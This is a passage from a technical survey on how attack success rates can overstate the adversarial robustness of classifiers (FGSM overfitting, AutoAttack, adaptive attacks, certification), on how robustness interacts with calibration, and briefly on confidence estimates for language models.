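These defences all added a component or a random step to a classifier, but training alone can also make a low attack success rate overstate robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step FGSM attacks with large perturbations overfitted to those attacks and had no robustness to PGD. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that this can happen suddenly and named it catastrophic overfitting.

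In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and tracked its accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Around epoch 23, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero.

FGSM makes this network look far more robust than the current RobustBench leader, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, but the network has no robustness against PGD. Both accuracies are for test images, so evaluating on held-out data doesn't expose the failure without a different attack.

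FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation only if the loss is linear within the budget. Training can therefore lower the network's loss by curving the loss surface so that following the gradient at the original image leads to a harmless point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget. It is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the gradients are unrelated. The alignment dropped sharply when overfitting occurred.

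Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. FGSM, which takes less computation, was a good substitute for PGD for more than 20 passes and then stopped being one within a single pass, so an early check would not have predicted the failure.

Another sign of overfitting is higher accuracy under attack than without it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this in the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose FGSM-trained network was most accurate on FGSM images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label.

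Wong and colleagues found that a small change to FGSM training, starting each attack from a random point within the budget, could prevent the collapse. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random starts per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
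| FGSM with a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best FGSM version took 12 minutes to train, and the PGD version took 69. But two of the FGSM networks differ only in the step size used in training, and one has 46% robust accuracy while the other has 0%. Clean accuracy doesn't help detect this failure, because it is higher for the network with 0% robust accuracy.

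Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full budget, up or down, so the network may learn to resist only those extreme changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by restricting PGD training to the extremes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

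They argue instead that a random start shortens the average perturbation, which keeps it where the loss is closer to linear. At 8/255, random-start perturbations are about as long as those from a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that shorter step reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third explanation, that the random start lets training recover after it has begun to overfit. In its experiments, the random-start version still collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Plain FGSM stayed robust longer when the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches each time overfitting appeared.

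Wong and colleagues presented the random start as a working fix, but later papers found that it only postpones the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass to the 70th. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, a random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes poorly aligned gradients and prevented the collapse at the larger budgets they tried.

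### How much PGD training overstates robustness

PGD training uses the same kind of target, so it could in principle fail in the same way. Uesato and colleagues looked for this with SPSA. The PGD-trained network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They call this evidence "far from conclusive", but no other defence they tested stayed robust.

Testing a network with the attack used to train it still overstates its robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on seven-step PGD and tested it with several attacks. The success rates below are calculated using its clean accuracy of 87.3%.

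| Attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 36% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 48% |

AutoAttack later reduced robust accuracy to 44.04%, so the training attack had overstated robust accuracy by about six percentage points. This error is small compared with the collapse of FGSM training, but larger than many of the differences between published defences.

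A longer search also found more errors on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 98.8% accuracy on clean images, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts. The attack success rate therefore rose from 5.7% to 9.6% with no change to the network or the perturbation budget.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many early evaluations used one or two attacks with settings that the defence's own designers had chosen. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to remove that choice. It runs four attacks that need no tuning by the user, and it counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

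- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, which the evaluator can then compare with the budget.
- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others.

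The second loss is useful because a higher cross-entropy doesn't always bring an image closer to an error. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. One perturbation leaves the classes with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another leaves them with 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first perturbation gives a higher cross-entropy (0.92 compared with 0.80), but only the second causes an error. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore select the first perturbation and fail.

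Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found that some failed attacks on a PGD-trained network had raised the loss as much as successful ones, but had spread the probability over several wrong classes. In these cases, which they call gradient traps, the gradients are usable but lead the attack to an input that the network still classifies correctly. The difference-of-logits ratio compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, so an attack that uses it gains less by spreading probability over several wrong classes.

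Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences, according to a survey by Talluri (2026), *AUTO-ART*. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Nearly all the original evaluations had therefore overstated robustness, as they would if obscurity were the main source of error.

RobustBench turned this test into a public leaderboard. It tests every network for a given dataset and budget with the same attacks, so differences in evaluation affect the ranking less. The leaderboard also records a lower accuracy when another attack finds more errors, as it did for the second-ranked network.

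### When defences adapt to the test

The formula for obscurity also applies to AutoAttack, because it is a fixed attack. A researcher who trains many versions of a network and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score is selecting partly for errors that AutoAttack misses. This can happen unintentionally. AutoAttack's four different searches make it harder than FGSM alone would, but they don't rule it out.

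Talluri describes an attack, Margin Decomposition, that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It targets networks in which one part of the attack's loss has a much larger gradient than another, which pushes the search in a poor direction. The result shows that all four of AutoAttack's attacks can miss errors that another attack finds, though it doesn't show how much of the gap came from tuning defences to AutoAttack.

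A low attack success rate can also overstate the robustness of randomised defences such as diffusion purification. This defence adds noise to an image, then removes it with an image-generating model in the hope of removing the adversarial perturbation too. According to Talluri, later work found that its apparent robustness fell sharply once attackers computed gradients correctly through the whole process and tested enough random draws.

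Testing a randomised defence once per image can overstate its robustness because an attacker may be able to try again. Suppose the defence classifies each adversarial image correctly on 70% of independent random draws. A test with one draw per image would measure about 70% robust accuracy on these images, but an attacker who submitted the same image ten times would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of causing at least one error.

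An adaptive attack is designed around the specific defence it targets. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector, based on a generative model, that flagged 99.7% of ordinary PGD images as suspicious, with false alarms on 1% of normal images. They then added a term to the attack's loss that favoured images to which the generative model assigned high likelihood. The classifier still misclassified the new images, and the detector flagged none of them.

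One defence resized and padded images at random. Attacking the average loss over many random draws, instead of the loss for one draw, reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1%. The attack needed only this change, which followed directly from how the defence worked.

Talluri reports that a 2018 study used adaptive attacks to break seven defences from a single machine-learning conference, and Xia and colleagues describe a later study that broke thirteen published defences. But adaptive attacks are hard to standardise because their strength depends on the designer's skill and effort. AutoAttack makes results comparable, but it is less likely than an adaptive attack to find the weaknesses of a particular defence.

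Even an established training method may need this scrutiny. TRADES, which trains a network to give similar predictions with and without an attack, can mask gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, the weight on its stability term, according to work that Talluri summarises. That work uses a diagnostic called the first-order stationarity condition. For a perturbation δ and loss gradient g, it is

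ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

This is the largest further increase in loss that the gradient predicts within the budget. It is zero when the gradient predicts no further increase, and a large value means the attack stopped too early. It misses some failed attacks because it is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, as in the rounding example. The TRADES results on RobustBench are less vulnerable to this problem than a PGD score would be, because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search.

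### Errors in the attack code

A low attack success rate can also come from a poor implementation of the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses AttackBench to compare 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Every attack has the same limit on forward and backward passes, so none looks better just by running longer.

For each attack, AttackBench plots the network's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. It then plots a combined curve showing the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. An attack's optimality score measures how close its curve comes to the combined curve, with 100% meaning that the two match at every budget.

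APGD, the method behind two of AutoAttack's four components, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A researcher who tested a defence with only the weaker version could wrongly report that it withstands APGD.

The score compares attacks with each other, so an attack with a perfect score can still miss some adversarial inputs. If all 102 attacks missed the same weakness, the combined curve wouldn't show it.

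Some simple checks can reveal that an attack is working badly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) checks that PGD finds more errors than FGSM, that 2,000 steps or many restarts find few additional errors, and that accuracy keeps falling as the perturbation budget grows. If one of these checks fails, the network probably has masked gradients or the attack is faulty. Passing them is weaker evidence that the attack works, because attacks that rely on the same gradients can fail together.

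### Other budgets and other changes

Even a perfect attack would measure robustness only within its budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and attacked them with 20-step PGD and three restarts. Budgets are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
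|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For the network trained at 0.1, doubling the budget to 0.2 raises the attack success rate from 15% to 90%. Testing only at 0.1 would miss this failure and make the two networks look similar.

Durgule also concludes that the path of an attack is a poor guide to robustness, but the evidence combines loss curves from attacks at 0.1 with robust accuracies from attacks at 0.2. During the attacks at 0.1, the average loss rose almost identically on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 for one and 0.440 for the other. The networks' robust accuracies differed by 60 percentage points at 0.2 but by only about two at 0.1, so one would expect similar loss curves at 0.1.

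At the first step of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2. The second network was more robust, so low alignment between gradients doesn't always mean low robustness. Low alignment does make it harder for PGD to find errors, though, and Durgule didn't run AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack, which might have found more.

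A low attack success rate can overstate robustness when the test limits how the attacker may change the input. Xia and colleagues separate this error from those caused by the attack's loss and search method. A real attacker doesn't have to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value and could rotate the image or shift parts of it. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 networks and nine kinds of attack, in which accuracy under the worst attack for each network was below random guessing. Resistance to one kind of attack can even make a network more vulnerable to another. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) found that several defences against the reconstruction of training images made networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

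### What a certificate adds

A low attack success rate shows only that one implementation of one attack found few errors at one budget. It never guarantees robustness, but it is stronger evidence when the evaluator has reason to think that the attack would have found errors if they existed, for example because gradient-free and adaptive attacks found almost no others.

A certificate works from the other side. It proves that no change within the budget can alter the prediction for a given input. The share of test images that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound:

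certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A network can't raise its certified accuracy by making adversarial inputs hard to find, because the proof has to cover every allowed perturbation. Training on a certificate can still produce a network with poor accuracy, but the certified accuracy can't overstate the network's robustness the way a low attack success rate did after FGSM training.

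Wong and colleagues give a rare comparison between an attack and an exact answer, using an optimisation method that can determine whether a small network has any adversarial input within the budget. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, their PGD-trained network had 99.20% clean accuracy, 97.66% accuracy under PGD and 96.7% exact robust accuracy. If all three figures cover the same images, PGD with fifty steps and ten restarts flipped 1.5% of them when it could have flipped 2.5%, so it missed about two-fifths of the vulnerable images on a small network and an easy dataset.

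The same method was too slow for these networks at a budget of 0.3, and for networks trained on larger datasets. Faster methods give looser bounds, so they may fail to certify an image even when the network is robust on it. For large networks, the gap between the lower bound on robust accuracy from certification and the upper bound from attacks can be too wide to show much about how robust the network is.

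Like attack results, certificates cover only particular test images, one budget and one kind of change, and they depend on correct software. Talluri cites a benchmark that found bugs in three established verification programs. A successful attack on a supposedly certified image would expose such a bug, so certified networks are worth attacking too.

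## Does training for one of the two improve or damage the other?

Adversarial training often worsens calibration on clean images because it leaves the network underconfident, but a mild version can improve calibration on corrupted images. Conversely, changing only a network's confidence can make it look far more robust than it is.

### Easily attacked inputs are worse calibrated

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for a link between the two properties within a single network. For each test image, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that altered the predicted class. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change and compared confidence with accuracy in each group.

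On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the networks were overconfident in every group of images. Calibration error was generally larger for images that could be attacked successfully with a small change, and close to zero for those that needed a large one. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the networks were relatively well calibrated on its most easily attacked images.

If a small change to an image is enough to change a network's prediction, the image lies near a decision boundary, and the network should be unsure about it. Ordinary networks are often confident about such images. They are less overconfident about images farther from the boundary, partly because nearly all of those predictions are right, and confidence can't exceed accuracy by much when accuracy is near 100%. This comparison is between images, not networks, so it doesn't show that a more robust network would be better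 calibrated.

Qin and colleagues used the link to improve label smoothing. Their method, AR-AdaLS, gives each of ten robustness groups its own target t for the correct class. After every pass through the data, it compares confidence and accuracy on the matching group of validation images and updates the target:

t ← t − α × (confidence − accuracy)

Suppose the network is 90% confident but 80% accurate on the most easily attacked validation images, and α is 0.1. The target for the most easily attacked training images then falls by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.01. The network still trains on unaltered images, so this is a calibration method, not a defence against attacks. The attack is used only to rank images by how easily they are attacked. Confidence couldn't rank them because it is close to 100% on nearly all training images.

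The table gives the ECE in percent for the same architecture trained in different ways.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 18.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | 14.0 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 16.3 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | – |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 13.2 |

The last two rows differ only in the grouping, so ranking images by robustness seems to help. The advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.16 percentage points, while sampling noise alone can produce an ECE of about 0.5% for a network with 95% accuracy, 10,000 test images and ten bins. On corrupted CIFAR-100, a version that needs less computation because it ranks the images only once, before training, has an ECE of 14.2%, slightly worse than temperature scaling.

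The largest gain was on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. AR-AdaLS reduced ECE there from 16.7% to 6.4%. Averaging five ordinary networks did about as well, at 6.5%, and adaptive smoothing with one group reached 9.6%. The comparison did not include temperature scaling.

### Adversarial training on clean images

*RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard of the same name, measured the calibration of its CIFAR-10 networks on clean images. The networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness had an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, and the worst had 70%. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reported that adversarial training raised calibration error from 3.06% to 20.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.70% to 9.03% on ImageNet.

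Most of the robust networks on the leaderboard were underconfident, so the best temperature was below 1. This is probably because adversarial training fits the network to attacked images, on which it is often wrong, and cross-entropy on those images favours low confidence. A network that resists attacks also can't change its output much between a clean image and its attacked version, so the low confidence carries over to the clean image.

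In the *RobustBench* tests, temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature, greatly reduced the calibration gap between robust and ordinary networks but didn't close it. Most networks trained for ℓ2 robustness were again worse calibrated than the ordinary network. One had a lower calibration error before temperature scaling (1.41% against 3.71%), and a different one had a marginally lower error after it (1.00% against 1.11%).

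Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, seem to contradict these results. They compared 71 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures and found the robust ones consistently less overconfident. But they define overconfidence as average confidence on wrong predictions, which falls with any general drop in confidence. By this definition, a network that is right 85% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.65 is less overconfident than one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.98. Yet the first network's ECE is 20%, and the second's is 3%.

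Grabinski and colleagues also report a lower average ECE on clean images for the robust CIFAR-10 networks (0.19) than for ordinary ones (0.67). The 0.67 can't be a standard ECE, because a network with 95% accuracy could reach it only if its average confidence were below 40%, and the paper describes these networks as highly confident. Its results on how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions are more useful. On clean images, confidence did this about equally well in both kinds of network. Under PGD, it still did so in the robust networks, but the ordinary ones were more confident when they were wrong.

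Architecture affects confidence too. Confidence was unusually low, with and without adversarial training, in two designs: one that normalises the network's features and weights, and one that combines three pretrained networks. Changing the method of shrinking feature maps between layers gave a robust network higher confidence in its right predictions and lower confidence in its wrong ones, and so did using a learnable activation function. Grabinski and colleagues present the activation function result as tentative because they had only one leaderboard network with an unusual activation function.

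### Corrupted and attacked images

The best evidence that adversarial training can improve calibration comes from networks trained with very small perturbations and tested on corrupted images. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size. They also trained networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. The table gives their results on corrupted images.

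| Data | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.4% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-100, corrupted | Ordinary | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet-100, corrupted | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet-100, corrupted | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 48.4% | 9.4% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the ℓ∞-trained network still has the lower ECE after temperature scaling, which reduces it to 6.7%, compared with 11.3% for the ordinary network. The improvement comes from accuracy on corrupted images, which rose by more than average confidence did. Assuming that both networks are overconfident in every bin, average confidence was 91.2% with ordinary training and 93.5% with ℓ∞ training. On ImageNet-100, where accuracy barely changed, ℓ∞ training made calibration worse.

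As the perturbation budget in adversarial training increased, ECE on CIFAR-10-C kept falling, but accuracy did not keep rising. At the usual budget of 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, lower than with ordinary training. Kireev and colleagues expected this because uniform predictions are perfectly calibrated. A low ECE on corrupted images at this budget therefore partly reflects a loss of information, as it does after mean replacement.

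The budget and the test images together explain most of the disagreement. An ordinary network is overconfident on corrupted images, so lowering its confidence improves calibration there. On clean images it is only slightly overconfident, and the same reduction makes it underconfident.

On attacked images, the result also depends on when training stops. *Soften to Defend* (2024) found that ECE on these images climbed rapidly during adversarial training. This is consistent with robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training. The paper's remedy, softer training labels, lowered ECE under both PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack. Unlike *RobustBench*, the paper found that adversarial training improved calibration on clean images too, so the clean result also varies with the training recipe.

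### When miscalibration looks like robustness

An attack chooses its changes to an input by measuring how the network's probabilities respond to small changes. If confidence is extreme, the probabilities barely respond, and the attack can fail even though the network is no more robust than before. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* with classifiers that label Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative.

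Suppose a review classifier's two logits differ by 4, and replacing one word reduces the difference to 3. The confidence falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, so the attack keeps the new word and looks for another replacement. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.1 changes the differences to 40 and 30, and both confidences are then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The replacement still moves the review just as far towards the decision boundary, but the confidence computed by the attack doesn't change.

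Raina and colleagues applied such a temperature to a trained classifier and also tested cases in which the extreme confidence arose by accident. The attack in the table, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms. Raina and colleagues recalibrated with ordinary temperature scaling, attacked the rescaled classifier, and then tested the resulting texts on the original.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy under attack | After recalibration |
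|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96% | 97.08% | 20.42% | – |
| Same, confidence raised | 88.96% | 99.98% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| Same, confidence lowered | 88.96% | 50.00% | 25.17% | 27.58% |
| Gradient normalisation | 88.56% | 99.96% | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.90% | 99.97% | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| PGD training | 88.24% | 97.56% | 26.70% | – |

Raising the classifier's confidence cut the attack success rate from 77% to 33%, and recalibration brought it back to 77%. The improvement could not have been real, because scaling by a temperature never changes the predicted class, so every text that fools the ordinary classifier also fools the overconfident one. Three other attacks gave the same result. Under a character-level attack, for example, raising the confidence increased accuracy from 20.11% to 65.60%, and recalibration reduced it to 21.64%.

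DDi adversarial training, which had shown promising results on images, accidentally produced the same illusion of robustness. Raina and colleagues traced its extreme confidence to a step that normalises the gradients during training. Adding that step to ordinary training, without any adversarial inputs, raised accuracy under attack to 53.03%. Recalibration cut the DDi classifier's apparent lead over the ordinary one from 41 percentage points to less than 3. PGD training without the normalisation had looked much weaker than DDi but was in fact more robust.

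Underconfidence hides less of a model's vulnerability to attack than overconfidence does, but it is harder to undo. The standard temperature fit left accuracy under attack at 27.58%, probably because the search has to find a suitable value in the narrow range between 0 and 1. Raina and colleagues then chose the temperature that minimised accuracy under attack on validation data, which lowered accuracy under attack to 20.86%. This search takes much longer, and against a commercial system it would also require many similar queries, which the operator might notice.

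Recalibration is therefore a useful check on a robustness score. If the attack succeeds more often on a rescaled copy of the network, the original score was too high, since the texts that fool the copy also fool the original. If the score stays the same, the network may still mask its gradients in some other way. For images, AutoAttack includes a partial safeguard, because its difference-of-logits ratio stays the same when all the logits are divided by one number.

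ECE alone would be a poor warning sign. The gap between average confidence and accuracy rises only from 8 percentage points for the ordinary classifier to 11 for the one with raised confidence, while accuracy under attack nearly triples.

Changing the temperature during training, however, can bring a real gain in robustness. A temperature of 200 pulls the predicted probabilities together, so the classifier needs logits that are further apart to fit the labels. Combined with gradient normalisation, this raised accuracy under the PWWS attack, measured after recalibration, from 21.36% to 31.49% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

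### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also damage calibration directly. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) defines attacks that distort a network's confidence without changing any predicted class. Their success rate is therefore zero by the usual measure, and monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal them. Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that prices loans by predicted risk. The lender would underestimate defaults if the network were overconfident and overprice its loans if the network were underconfident.

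They tested four such attacks, which raise or lower the probability of either the correct class or the predicted class. The table gives calibration error in percent, measured with equal-mass bins.

| Data and budget | Training | No attack | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 3.06 | 18.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.69 | 25.59 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Ordinary | 3.70 | 47.23 |
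| ImageNet, 2/255 | Adversarial | 9.03 | 13.54 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training protects calibration well against attacks. On CIFAR-10, attacks change the calibration error of the adversarially trained network less than that of the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network is worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary network is under the worst one. An attack that raises the probability of the predicted class reduces the calibration error of the adversarially trained networks from 20.69% to 11.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.03% to 0.91% on ImageNet, as one would expect if these networks are underconfident.

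### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also derive limits on how much harm such attacks can do. They start from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. For each input, it gives an ℓ2 radius within which the predicted class can't change, and a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the confidence there. The worst attack on the Brier score lowers confidence to l on right predictions and raises it to u on wrong ones:

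certified Brier score = (1/N) × [Σ over right predictions of (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong predictions of u²]

Suppose a network makes ten predictions at confidence 0.8, eight of them right, and an attack can move each confidence by up to 0.1. Its Brier score for correctness is 0.16 without an attack and at most 0.234 with one. In the worst case, the eight right predictions have confidence 0.7 and the two wrong ones 0.9, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.42.

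The worst case for ECE is generally harder to find because it depends on the bins. If an attack moved right and wrong predictions into the same bin, their errors would partly cancel, and slightly different confidences could raise ECE more. Emde and colleagues therefore search over confidences and bin assignments together. On some ImageNet tests, their search found an ECE about 0.2 higher than gradient ascent on a smooth calibration loss did.

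A search can miss the worst case, so its result is only an approximate certificate. The Brier score gives a strict but looser limit, because ECE can never exceed the square root of that score. In the example, this limit is 0.48. Both certificates cover only inputs whose predicted class is certified at the chosen radius, so they exclude the inputs on which the network is easiest to fool.

### A loss with both penalties

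A simple combined loss adds the stability term of TRADES and a single-bin calibration penalty to cross-entropy:

loss = NLL(x) + β × KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) + λ × |accuracy − average confidence|

The calibration penalty, which compares accuracy with confidence on clean images, conflicts with the stability penalty when the network is underconfident on clean images and even less confident on attacked ones. The calibration penalty then raises confidence on clean images, while the stability penalty lowers it towards the level on attacked images.

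Take a two-class network with 85% clean accuracy, a confidence of 0.65 on every clean image and 0.55 on every attacked one, and look at images whose predicted class the attack leaves unchanged. The derivatives with respect to clean confidence are

- −0.88 for NLL, from (0.65 − 0.85)/(0.65 × 0.35)
- 0.42β for the stability penalty, from ln(0.65/0.35) − ln(0.55/0.45)
- −λ for the calibration penalty.

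With β = 5, the derivative of the loss with respect to the clean confidence is about 1.2 − λ. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so unless λ is above about 1.2, training lowers the clean confidence even though it is already 20 percentage points too low.

This conflict need not reduce robust accuracy, because temperature scaling can raise clean confidence afterwards. But one temperature can't make the network calibrated on clean and attacked images alike. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and therefore

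clean ECE + attacked ECE ≥ (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) − (clean confidence − attacked confidence)

A network with 85% clean accuracy and 53% robust accuracy can be calibrated on both clean and attacked inputs only if its average confidence falls by 32 percentage points under attack. If the stability penalty limits the fall to 10 points, the two calibration errors add up to at least 22 points. Higher robust accuracy narrows the gap between the two accuracies, which reduces the conflict between the penalty and calibration.

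### Experiments that train for both

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes on attacked images. The target for clean images is still full certainty, so the method does little for clean calibration. In tests by Qin and colleagues, its ECE was 2.37% on CIFAR-10, against 2.49% for ordinary training, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, against 6.11%.

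In their adversarial calibration training, Emde and colleagues instead search for the perturbation that most damages calibration, measured by the Brier score or by their certified calibration error, and then minimise cross-entropy on the perturbed image. They applied this for ten epochs to CIFAR-10 networks that had already been adversarially trained. The table gives the approximate certified calibration error, in percent, for the best networks among those with nearly the highest certified accuracy.

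| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Brier version | Calibration-error version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90 | 9.97 | 10.06 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83 | 27.07 | 27.22 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30 | 41.32 | 42.16 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36 | 52.13 | 47.08 |

Calibration under attack improved without a loss of certified accuracy, so the two aims are at least partly compatible. Further adversarial training alone did not achieve the same calibration. But the gains were small at small radii, and at large radii the calibration error was still far too high for the confidences to be useful. The Brier version did as well as the more complicated one except at the largest radius, and both had only a marginal effect on ImageNet.

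Lin, Watson and colleagues (2023) use one regulariser for both calibration and adversarial robustness in *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification*. It pulls a network's predictions towards a chosen distribution, such as one that favours no class, unless the training labels outweigh it. They report better uncertainty estimates and greater adversarial robustness, with a small loss of performance on clean data. A regulariser that lowers confidence can also weaken the gradients an attack follows, so any robustness gain from it should be confirmed on a rescaled network.

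*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with text descriptions. It finds that attacks often reduce CLIP's uncertainty as well as its accuracy. Its loss aligns the full distribution of predictions on clean and attacked images, including their uncertainty, whereas earlier methods mainly matched the logits. The paper reports much better calibration, competitive robustness and no loss of clean accuracy.

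*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) trains a segmentation model alongside an attacker that alters its images. The calibration loss compares the model's uncertainty with its error at each pixel and is high where the model is confident but wrong or unsure but right. One part of the loss holds the uncertainty fixed and sends its sign-reversed gradient to the attacker, which learns to produce these mismatches. Another part holds the error fixed and trains the model to be less certain where its errors are large and more certain where they are small.

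## What changes when the network is a language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, which makes both metrics harder to define. Calibration error depends on how researchers obtain a confidence score from the model, and attack success depends on which replies they count as failures.

### Where the confidence comes from

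The softmax gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This can understate the model's confidence in the answer, because other wordings of the same answer also have some probability. Some researchers average the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.85 in this example.

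Researchers can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten replies agree, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Or they can ask the model to state a percentage with its answer, which takes only one reply and no access to token probabilities.

The three numbers can differ for the same answer, so each has its own calibration error. *GRACE* (2025), a quiz benchmark that compares models with people, scores token-based and stated confidence separately. It found that even the strongest models were less confident than people in right answers and more confident in wrong ones.

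The wording of the prompt can also affect calibration, as Scale AI, a company that runs model leaderboards, found when it tested OpenAI's o3 on school mathematics problems. The company notes that repeated sampling gives better calibration on short factual questions but takes too much computation on hard reasoning problems.

### Rewarding an honest percentage

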